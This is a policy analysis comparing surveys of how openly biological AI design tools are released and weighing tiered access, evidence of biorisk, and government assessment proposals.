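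Some chatbot companies also release their models openly. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, cites the open weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 and of R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Teran reports, however, that Alibaba may be shifting from open to closed releases to make money.

### Exceptions in both directions

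Many academic groups now build on models that companies released. Meta published the weights of its protein model ESM-2, and Google DeepMind did the same for its AlphaFold2. About a quarter of the fine-tuned models in Epoch AI's database build on one of these two. Some of the openness that surveys credit to universities therefore depends on a company having released its weights first.

A single company can also release some models openly and restrict others. Boltz-2, which predicts protein structures, is among Teran's examples of a widely used open tool. Boltz, the company that now develops the Boltz models, has also agreed to train models on private data from the drug maker Pfizer. An inventory that labelled Boltz "open" because of Boltz-2 would miss the models it builds for Pfizer. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold2's weights public but gives AlphaFold 3's only to approved non-commercial applicants.

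Academic groups sometimes restrict use as well. The Institute for Protein Design, which later made RFdiffusion free for everyone, published the code of its earlier structure predictor RoseTTAFold under a permissive licence but allowed only non-commercial use of the weights. Public bodies can control access more strictly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, reports that Carter and Butchello based their proposals for managed access partly on the experience of national laboratories, international collaborations and small organisations. These organisations had all struggled to find established resources for assessing biosecurity risk or implementing access controls.

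Most restrictions on university models are probably less deliberate than those on company models. Universities built most of the models in Epoch AI's database, so many of the models with public inference code but no recorded weights must be theirs, and some of the groups may not have uploaded the weights.

These examples show that both halves of the common view have exceptions, but people remember exceptions because they are unusual. ESM-2 and AlphaFold2 are among the most widely used models in the field, and either would receive more attention than a hundred little-known company models with private weights. A count is needed to show which pattern is typical.

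The surveys don't test why developers choose one mode over another. Academic norms and careers reward openness. The University of Virginia commentator, who serves on promotion committees, writes that they now credit public code and weights but mostly not managed releases. Rivera adds that most academic groups can't afford to run a server for outside users. Funders' rules may encourage or discourage openness, and Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap hosting for developers who manage access properly. Companies need revenue, which can lead them to keep a tool secret, charge for access or release it free to attract customers.

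### Models that companies never publish

Epoch AI searched academic databases and acknowledges that it has limited insight into the models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use. University groups usually want to publish papers about their models, while drug companies may have good reasons not to. Leaving out unpublished models can make companies look more open than they are.

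Suppose companies build 100 models, publish papers on 30 and release the weights of 18. Universities also build 100, publish papers on 90 and release the weights of 45.

| Invented numbers | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Models built | 100 | 100 |
| Models described in a paper | 30 | 90 |
| Models with open weights | 18 | 45 |
| Open share found by a survey of papers | 60% | 50% |
| Open share of all models built | 18% | 45% |

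In this example, a survey of papers would find companies slightly more open than universities, although universities release two and a half times as large a share of the models they build. The survey measures only the open share among models that get a paper, which is 60% for the companies. Only 30% of the companies' models get a paper, so the share of all their models that is open is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18%. With the same 60% open, the companies would have to publish papers on 75 of their 100 models to match the universities' 45%.

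The calculation assumes that a model without a paper is not open. This is usually reasonable, since few companies that keep a model secret also put its weights online. But some developers post weights with only a web page or a short technical note, and a survey of papers would miss these models. If companies did this often, the bias would be smaller and could reverse.

If the assumption mostly holds, knowing the bias helps in interpreting any future result from Epoch AI's download. If company models with papers are less open than university models with papers, the gap across all models is probably larger. If the two groups look equally open, companies are probably still more restrictive overall. Only a finding that companies look clearly more open would be hard to interpret, because the omission of unpublished models could account for the whole difference, as it does in the invented example.

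Someone who wants to know how many tools the public can download needs only the 18 and the 45, because a model that never leaves a company's servers adds nothing to public access. The missing models, which companies keep secret, matter for describing how companies behave and for knowing what the most capable tools can do. Teran notes that keeping such models private may protect against some kinds of misuse but also makes it harder for outsiders to know what they can do. Rivera describes a milder version of the problem with AlphaFold 3. Scientists complained in an open letter that even the journal's peer reviewers had been refused the code, which they said had prevented an objective evaluation.

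The bias could also grow. Teran thinks large investments by AI companies could shift innovation in biology from universities to industry. If more of the strongest new models came from companies that don't publish, the share of open models in a survey of papers could stay the same while the public had access to a shrinking part of the field's capabilities.

No public source gives the number of unpublished company models, but researchers could estimate it without learning anything commercially sensitive. They could ask a sample of biotechnology and drug companies, in confidence, how many biological models they had trained since September 2024, how many of those they had described in a paper and how many outsiders could download. The estimate would be rough, since the most secretive companies might not answer. But even a rough share of models described in papers would show whether Epoch AI's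 database contains most company models or only a small part of them.

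## Why the surveys give different figures

The Global Risk Index classed 61.5% of its highest-rated tools as fully open source, while Epoch AI found open weights for only 23% of the models in its 2026 database. Both figures can be right because the two surveys covered different tools, used different tests of openness and relied on different evidence. The table compares their methods. Epoch AI also built the 2025 dataset in the middle column.

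| | Global Risk Index | 2025 dataset | 2026 database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | 2025 | February 2026 |
| Number counted | 57 tools, from an inventory of 1,131 | More than 360 models | 1,196 model versions |
| How chosen | State-of-the-art tools in eight categories | Capability, scale or scientific impact | Keyword search of academic databases, plus well-known models added by hand |
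| Period covered | Mostly the 18 months before the research | All years, with a systematic search from 2020 | Since about September 2024 |
| Who did the coding | The researchers | The researchers, mostly from publications | Gemini, with a person checking 72 entries |
| Meaning of "open" | At least one open component or, separately, "fully open source" | Labels for weights and their terms of use, filled in for 24% of models | A separate label for each part that the paper describes as public |
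| Licences | Not in the published summaries | Partly, through the access labels | No |
| Safeguards | Not in the published summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Headline result | 61.5% of the 13 top-rated tools fully open source | Fewer than 3% with safeguards | 23% with open weights, 3.2% with safeguards |

### The gap between 61.5% and 23%

The surveys' different definitions probably make the gap look smaller than it is. A fully open tool has public weights, so at least 61.5% of the 13 top-rated tools should have open weights. If both surveys counted open weights, the gap would be at least 38 points.

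Definitions are unlikely to explain nearly the whole gap, because they could do so only if the index's researchers checked just for public code. Zakaria's looser wording would allow that reading, but the researchers counted tools with a single open component separately. If they did check only for code, the figure to compare with 61.5% would be Epoch AI's 58% for inference code, and the remaining gap would be smaller than the effect of reclassifying one of the 13 tools.

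The two surveys don't clearly disagree about the share of tools with at least one open component. In the index, it is 82.5% of 57 tools. In Epoch AI's database, it must be at least 58%, because that many models have public inference code, and at most about 96%, because 3.8% are available only through an API.

The sources of evidence explain more of the difference, because the 23% leaves out weights that the papers don't mention. The next table shows how many models with unmentioned weights there would have to be for the true share to reach various levels. The 35% comes from applying the ratio of weights to code in Eaves and colleagues' audit of 50 models, and the 46% is the share of models in that audit with weights. The last column gives the chance that 13 models drawn at random would include at least eight with open weights.

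| True share with open weights | Models whose public weights Epoch AI missed | Chance of at least 8 in 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 35% | 144 | 5% |
| 46% | 275 | 20% |
| 61.5% | 461 | 62% |

The evidence alone could close the gap only if Gemini had missed public weights for half of the models without an open-weights label. That is probably too many, because the database would then have more models with public weights than with recorded inference code, and weights are of little use without the code.

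If the true share is 46%, chance could explain the rest of the gap, since one in five random samples of 13 models would include at least eight with open weights. If it is 35%, chance is a poor explanation, and the 13 tools probably differ from the typical model in the database.

The figures probably differ because the surveys cover different kinds of tools. The 13 came from a shortlist of leading tools, which other laboratories want to run, and availability counted towards their rating. Epoch AI's database includes hundreds of little-known models, some research agents that have no weights of their own, and 22 frontier LLMs, most of which companies keep private. Differences in capability are a less likely reason, because the index's researchers found no correlation between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility.

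The 13 tools are also too few to affect Epoch AI's percentage much. If all 13 were in its database, with open weights recorded for eight, the share of the other 1,183 models with open weights would be 22.6%. The tools at the top of the index could therefore be mostly open even if most models in the field are not.

The choice of tools is probably the most important cause. If the true share is about 35%, incomplete evidence accounts for about 12 of the 38.5 points between the two figures, and the choice of tools accounts for most of the rest. If the true share is 46%, incomplete evidence accounts for 23 points and is the larger cause. The 35% estimate is more plausible, because the audited models were probably more likely than most to have public weights. But both estimates rely on that one small audit, so the choice of tools is only somewhat more likely than not to be the larger cause.

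Epoch AI's public file marks the 72 notable models, which allows a partial test of whether prominence explains the gap. About 50 of the 72 are probably not frontier LLMs. If about half of these 50 have open weights, compared with a fifth of the little-known models, prominence would explain much of the gap. The evidence would be similar for both groups, because the person who checked the notable models also worked from the papers. With 50 models, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

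### One tool under both coding schemes

A hypothetical university group might post the code and weights for its protein-design model in one GitHub repository, but the only sentence about access in its paper gives the address of the code.

Epoch AI's keyword search would find the paper if its abstract contained phrases such as "protein design" and "deep learning". If the paper passed the screening, Gemini would copy the sentence about the code as evidence and assign the label "Open source". It would not assign "Open weights", because no sentence mentions the weights. The instructions require both labels if a sentence announces both code and weights, so adding "and model weights" to the sentence about the code would move the model into the 23%. A reviewer would check the access labels only if the model qualified as notable, and would work from the same paper.

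The same model would probably not appear in the Global Risk Index's openness figures, because few tools made the shortlist. If it did, the researchers would assess its maturity and availability. An assessor checking how easily people can obtain it would probably open the repository and find the weights. The model would then count towards the 82.5% with an open component, but towards the 61.5% only if it also received the highest rating and the researchers considered the release complete. An assessor who relied on the paper would know only about the code, so the model would count towards the 82.5% at most.

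To make its 23% comparable with the index's figure, Epoch AI would have to check a sample of repositories, leave out frontier LLMs and agents, and count each tool once instead of counting each version. The index's researchers would have to publish their rule for "fully open source" and what share of all 57 tools have public weights. Both groups would also need to report on leading tools from the same months. The index covers the 18 months before its research and appeared in September 2025, so its window must have opened by March 2024, at least six months before Epoch AI's start date.

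The index's researchers could separate the causes without naming any tools. They know which 57 tools they assessed, and Epoch AI's access labels are public, so they could look up each tool in the database and publish only the totals. If 30 tools appeared in both, and the researchers had found public weights for 20 of them while Epoch AI had recorded 12, the choice of tools could not explain the difference of eight.

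### What the hackathon study found missing

A survey's percentages also depend on which tools its search missed. A policy paper that Manlangit and colleagues wrote at a hackathon in April 2026 provides one of the few outside checks on Epoch AI's coverage. They had country data for only 103 of their 361 protein engineering models (29%), and some influential tools were missing.

The number 361 can be confusing because Epoch AI's older biology dataset also once contained 361 models in total. The hackathon team must have used the 2026 database, since its list includes RFdiffusion3, which came out after that count.

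The 29% figure is a poor measure of coverage. Epoch AI has organisation data for 72% of all its models, so about 260 of the 361 protein engineering models should have it if the rate is the same in every category. Finding the countries still takes work, because the public file lists the organisations behind each paper but not their countries. Manlangit and colleagues describe their American models as "exact-match" entries from a comparison of two Epoch AI databases, a comparison that may have excluded models that appear in only one. The 258 models without a country probably lack one more because time was short than because data was missing.

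The missing tools are more informative. The table lists the tools they name and the most likely explanation for each.

| Tool | First release | What they reported | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 2022 | Missing | Older than the start date |
| RFdiffusion | 2023 at the latest | In Epoch AI's general database, but not among the 361 | Older than the start date |
| ESM-2 | 2022 | Listed as general purpose | Choice of category |
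| ESM3 | 2024 | Listed as general purpose | Choice of category |
| RFdiffusion2 and RFdiffusion3 | 2025 | Among the 361, but not in the general database | Gap in the general database |

The database covers only recent models, so it omits ProteinMPNN and the original RFdiffusion, which came out before its start date. Both are still widely used, and a list of the tools the public can download today would need to include them and other older models. ProteinMPNN's absence would be a gap only if Epoch AI's older dataset, which covers earlier years, also lacked it.

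ESM-2 is also older than the start date, but it may have an entry because the database links each fine-tuned model to its base model, and 58 newer models are based on ESM-2. ESM3 came out a few months before September 2024, but its paper appeared in *Science* in January 2025, and Epoch AI usually uses the publication date as the release date.

ESM-2 and ESM3 are missing from the protein list because Epoch AI gave Gemini conflicting instructions. It told Gemini to put models that focus on one domain, such as proteins, in the category for that domain. But it also gave ESM as an example of a general-purpose model, although ESM-2 was trained only on protein sequences. The database has a second column that lists every category that could reasonably apply to a model. Filtering the 1,196 models by that column would probably bring ESM-2 and ESM3 back into the protein list.

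The only clear gap in the table is that Epoch AI's general database, which covers AI models of all kinds, lacks the two newer versions of RFdiffusion. Manlangit and colleagues conclude that broad registries undercount specialised protein tools. This undercounting matters for policies that rely on such registries, but it is not evidence against the 2026 database.

The study therefore names no influential tool from after September 2024 that the 2026 database lacks. That is mildly reassuring, but the team was looking for American and British models and did not test coverage systematically. Gaps are likely in some areas. For protein engineering, the main keyword search required one of five phrases, such as "protein folding" or "de novo design". Epoch AI's definition of protein engineering also includes antibody design and enzyme engineering, and a paper on either topic might use none of those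 phrases. Searches by concept and in a second database probably caught some of these papers, but could not catch models that companies never publish.

To measure the gaps, someone could compile a separate list of, say, 100 protein models from conference programmes since September 2024 and count how many are in the database. The Global Risk Index's inventory would work less well, because its search shared some keywords with the database's and may have missed the same papers.

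Even many missing models would probably change the 23% figure less than unmentioned weights do. If the database contained only 70% of the relevant models, and 33% of the missing ones had open weights, the overall share would be 26%. If only 13% of the missing ones had open weights, it would be 20%.

### Whether openness is rising or falling

The published figures don't show a trend in either direction, because each comes from a different group of tools and a different method. In order of publication, they fall from 61.5% in 2025 to 23% in 2026, but the differences between the methods are large enough to produce the whole apparent fall. The audited models from 2021 to 2024, 46% of which had public weights, may seem to confirm the decline, but that figure also comes from a different group and method.

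RAND refers to the "increasing accessibility" of biological AI tools in its description of the Risk Index Observatory, but the Global Risk Index measured accessibility only once. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive". Tools may well have become more accessible because they are easier to use, for example through web pages or chat interfaces, even if the share of developers who publish weights stayed the same or fell.

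The number of open tools can also rise while their share falls. If 300 tools came out in one two-year period and 40% had open weights, 120 open tools would be available. If 600 came out in the next two years and 30% had open weights, that would add 180. Developers would have become more restrictive on average, but people could download 300 open tools instead of 120. The total number of open tools is almost certainly growing, because the number of new tools has risen quickly and developers can rarely take back weights that others have copied.

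Epoch AI's 2026 database comes closest to measuring the share of models with open weights, because it applies one set of rules to all its models and records release dates. Comparing the earlier and later halves, about 600 models each, would make a change of about five percentage points detectable. But the measured share would also rise if authors have become more likely to mention weights in their papers, even if they post them no more often. The dates are also approximate, as ESM3 shows, and the database covers only about 17 months.

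A better measurement would use the upload histories that GitHub and Hugging Face keep. Researchers could draw 200 papers at random from each year since 2021 and check whether the weights were public within six months of the paper. The fixed period matters because older tools have had more time to add weights. With 200 papers per year, researchers could detect a change of about nine or ten percentage points between two years. They would miss weights that developers had since deleted, so they would need to record empty or missing repositories separately.

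## What policy writers conclude from the figures

Policy writers usually quote the surveys' percentages without the definitions and sample sizes behind them. They use these figures in a debate that began before the surveys existed. Some writers want developers to restrict access to the riskiest tools soon, some think openness is no cause for alarm, and others want governments to find out more first. Each position depends on different survey results, and none depends on the most quoted percentages.

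### The wording in the International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives governments an overview of research on AI risks and makes no policy recommendations. It covers the two 2025 surveys in two sentences. Citing the Global Risk Index, Bengio and colleagues write that 23% of the leading tools have "high misuse potential", because of what the tools can do and how easily people can get them, and that 61.5% of that group were fully open source. They cite Villalobos and Atanasov's 2025 announcement for the finding that only 3% of 375 tools had safeguards.

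The summary is mostly fair. It limits the 23% to leading tools and mentions that accessibility contributed to the rating. But it leaves out the counts, so readers can't tell that only eight of the 57 tools (14%) were both top-rated and fully open. "High misuse potential" is also stronger than the index's label, "recommended action", which marks tools for closer assessment. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the index, belonged to the writing group, so the phrase is probably not an outsider's misreading. Readers who don't know the index could still take the phrase to mean that someone had tested the tools and found them dangerous.

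In a box of key points in the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues go further and write that "most biological AI tools are open-weight", with no source beside the claim. Neither of the surveys they cite establishes this, and Epoch AI's 2026 database, published the same month, recorded open weights for only 23% of models. For the true share to exceed half, Gemini would have to have missed public weights for at least 324 (35%) of the 921 models without the label. That is possible but unlikely, since Eaves and colleagues found weights for only 46% of the models they audited, which were probably more open than most. The claim might be true of leading tools alone, since between eight and 47 of the index's 57 tools had open weights, if "fully open source" includes the weights.

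### How the figures become "open-source and lack guardrails"

*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 Transformer article, seems to combine the two findings in its claim that most biological design tools "are open-source and lack guardrails". Whether this is true depends on what "open-source" means. In Epoch AI's 2026 database, 3.2% of models have a recorded safeguard, so excluding them would lower the open share by at most 3.2 percentage points under any definition.

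| Meaning of "open source" | Share of models | Share that also lack a recorded safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Public inference code | 58% | 55–58% |
| Public weights, or else both training code and training data | 23–51% | 20–51% |
| Public weights | 23% | 20–23% |

The clause is right if it refers to public code and probably wrong if it refers to public weights. The article's argument depends on public weights, because its next point is that nobody can take back dangerous capabilities once they are online, and publishing inference code alone does not put them online. The second half of the clause is better supported, although Epoch AI counted only safeguards that developers had described.

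The same article reports that the index found no correlation between open availability and misuse potential, and concludes that potentially dangerous tools are "no less accessible than harmless ones". That conclusion also claims slightly too much, since the researchers compared leading tools with one another, not dangerous tools with harmless ones.

In 2024, before anyone had counted, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the "vast majority" of cutting-edge biological tools were open source. He defined these as tools that users can download, modify and run, which requires the weights. The index is the best available check on his claim, but it doesn't settle it. In the index, 82.5% of tools had at least one open component, so the share with open weights could be that high or much lower.

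### Why a share of open tools is not a measure of risk

Suppose a field has 1,000 tools, 300 of them open, and only five of the open ones could give real help to someone with harmful aims. Restricting access to those five would remove most of the danger from open release, but the open share would fall only from 30% to 29.5%. Restricting access to 200 of the other open tools instead would cut the share to 10% and leave the danger unchanged.

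The share misses this because it gives every tool equal weight. A rough expression for the risk that a set of released tools adds is

added risk = Σ *n*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

where, for each tool *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of people who would try to misuse it, *d*ᵢ is how much the tool raises their chance of success, and *h*ᵢ is the harm if they succeed. Openness mostly affects *n*ᵢ, because anyone can obtain an open tool and its developer can't monitor or stop them. It says little about *d*ᵢ, which is close to zero for most tools. It is also close to zero for a capable tool if an equally good one is already public. Carter and Butchello likewise argue that risk depends both on a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and on how likely someone is to succeed in using it for harm.

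None of the inventories measures *d*ᵢ, how much a tool would change the outcome for a particular person. The index's capability ratings come closest, but they describe only what a tool can do. Guerra explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step, after which someone would still face technical, operational and motivational barriers. She adds that the risk across the whole process is very hard to test. Bengio and colleagues note that most evaluations examine one tool at a time, so they could understate or overstate the risk of several tools used together.

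Risk can also rise while the open share stays the same. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that language-model agents can carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise users need. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several tools within one research project. If they become good at this, a tool released in 2023 could become useful to many more people without any change to its licence or files.

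### The case for tiered access

The argument for restricting access is that developers can still release a restricted tool if it proves harmless, having only delayed some research, but cannot undo the release of a tool that proves dangerous. It can therefore make sense to restrict a tool that is probably harmless, if the harm would be large enough in the unlikely case that it is dangerous.

Restricting every tool on these grounds would have serious downsides, because most would have done no harm. Carter and Butchello therefore sort tools into four risk levels and set conditions for each. They developed the framework from interviews with more than 20 experts and a workshop in September 2025.

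| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may obtain the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model, not validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to have it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
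| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A tool belongs on a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Licences would also become stricter, allowing users to pass a level 2 tool only to other identifiable, legitimate users and barring them from sharing tools at levels 3 and 4.

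The framework would affect many more tools than the 13 that the index rated highest. Under level 2, laboratories could no longer publish the weights of a general protein model, even a low-risk one, for anonymous download. Carter and Butchello compare the check at this level to the registration that many scientific resources already require, but they acknowledge that small groups with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain it. Tests of legitimacy also tend to favour well-known institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South, so Carter and Butchello want flexible criteria.

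This position depends on some concerning tools being openly available and on developers doing too little about it on their own. The evidence supports both claims reasonably well. The index lists eight fully open tools in its highest group, and whether they make up 61.5% or 40% of such tools does not affect the asymmetry. Capability and accessibility are not correlated, and Epoch AI found 17 safeguards among 1,174 models other than frontier LLMs, which suggests that few developers choose to hold back.

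The urgency is harder to support. Tiered access can't do much about the eight tools that are already public, so its value depends on how many comparable tools developers are about to release, which no survey has measured. The index's groups also don't correspond to the four levels. Carter and Butchello recommend the index's rubric for judging capabilities, but its final ratings also reflect maturity and availability, so a tool in the highest group might belong on level 2. They expect fewer tools at the higher levels but give no number.

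RAND's August 2026 study reaches a similar conclusion about access but relies on it less, describing nine measures that would work in layers. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, through steps such as managed access and safeguards for open-source models. One extends the screening of products and customers for biological precursors. Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks, and two detect misuse by monitoring the use of AI models and sharing warning signs.

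The researchers want several layers of defense because people with harmful aims have different resources. Losing access to information or materials might stop an individual with few resources, but according to the key takeaways in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, states and other well-resourced groups may be able to get around such controls. Open release also affects some layers more than others. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on a user's own computer, so a large number of capable open tools would weaken the detection measures. Screening orders for synthetic DNA works the same way whether the customer used an open tool, a closed one or none.

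RAND argues against waiting because some safeguards will take years to build. That reasoning applies even if the most dangerous tools don't exist yet. Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", and she proposes tiered access for the datasets most relevant to misuse, which could limit future models as well as current ones. RAND also warns that several measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. The 57 leading tools in the index came from developers in 24 countries, which supports this concern.

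### The case that the evidence of risk is weak

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence that AI makes biological harm more likely. They concluded that popular concerns went beyond the evidence and that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

These writers argue that biological AI tools still perform unevenly on the tasks they were built for. Several studies found, for example, that structures predicted by AlphaFold were less useful than experimental ones for the docking software that drug designers use. Progress is likely to be slow and irregular because good training data are expensive to produce and often proprietary. The tools also produce only predictions or designs on a computer, and making something physical from them takes expertise, materials and money. The writers conclude that the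 risk is mostly limited to states and other sophisticated users. They also knew of no case in which anyone had used a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm.

If they are right, a high share of open tools is not alarming, and restrictions would mainly burden scientists. Guerra, who favours some restrictions, says biological data is open because the field exists to make discoveries and save lives.

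Peppin and colleagues wrote before the main surveys, and their conclusion doesn't depend on exactly what share of tools is open. Extending it to the whole field, though, requires assuming that most open tools pose little risk. The index gives this some support, because its researchers saw no need for immediate action on 29 of the 57 tools. The share needing no immediate action is probably higher among the thousand or so tools outside the shortlist, since those are generally less advanced, though nobody has rated them. But the 13 tools in the highest group could be dangerous even if most tools are harmless, and the case for tiered access is mainly about tools like those.

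Later evidence on the individual steps is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used a biological foundation model to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. This weakens the claim that the tools are too unreliable to matter. Lee and colleagues' agents weaken the argument that using the tools requires expertise, though only for first interactions with a tool. However, Transformer describes a trial by the non-profit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either a mid-2025 language model or only the internet. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model did not help significantly. Laboratory skill was still a barrier, at least for people using those models.

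The absence of known cases of misuse is weaker evidence about open tools than about hosted ones. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, recently disclosed by Anthropic, in which people concealed which country they were in while trying to get Claude's help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Anthropic could detect these attempts because Claude runs on its servers, but the developer of a downloadable protein model would never see equivalent ones. A successful attack would probably become known either way, so Peppin and colleagues' point still counts against the idea that open tools are already causing harm, but it gives little information about how often people try to misuse them.

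Peppin and colleagues warn against reading their paper as a dismissal of the risk. They ask researchers to study the whole process that leads to harm, to concentrate on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models, and to reassess each new generation of systems.

### The case for regular government assessments

Halstead proposes that governments list potentially dangerous capabilities and estimate how much risk a tool with each one would create. They would then search published papers from universities and companies for signs that existing tools have these capabilities, and repeat the exercise regularly. Depending on the results, they could order closer testing, fund research on safeguards, issue voluntary guidance or introduce regulation.

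He recommends reading papers because the usual ways of assessing chatbots work badly for biological tools. Testers can ask a chatbot for information that experts already have, but testing a biological tool this way might produce dangerous information that nobody had before, and confirming it could require hazardous experiments. The computing power used for training is also a poor guide. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences above a certain threshold, and Halstead found only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it. According to Transformer, President Trump has since rescinded the order.

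A literature review costs relatively little and does not commit a government to any action, so it appeals to people who disagree about the size of the risk. Its results could support either restricting the tools or holding off. Halstead thinks most biological tools present limited risks, but he also wants governments to require screening of all gene synthesis orders without waiting for the assessments.

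This proposal depends on the survey finding that the field changes quickly, and that finding is well supported. The Global Risk Index found rapid growth in every category, so a single assessment soon becomes outdated. The index also shows that outside researchers can carry out such an assessment, and its planned successor, the Risk Index Observatory, would repeat it.

The surveys give less reason to expect that a government could learn much from papers. Epoch AI probably missed many public weights when it read papers, and neither survey could cover models that companies never publish. Capabilities may be easier to find than weights, because authors usually want to report what their model can do. But authors describing a drug-design tool have no reason to discuss the misuse potential that assessors are looking for. Halstead also recommends that governments keep the results private to avoid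 drawing attention to dangerous information. Outsiders could not then check the ratings, just as they cannot check those of the index's unnamed tools.

The main conflict with the case for tiered access is over timing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Open release makes waiting riskier, because Halstead's reviews would cover tools that developers have already released. If governments reviewed the field once a year and developers released tools at a steady rate, a new tool would be public for six months on average before its first review. Halstead suggests that governments may eventually need to approve especially high-risk tools before publication. Carter and Butchello would have developers consider the risk level before they train a model, though they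 acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment.
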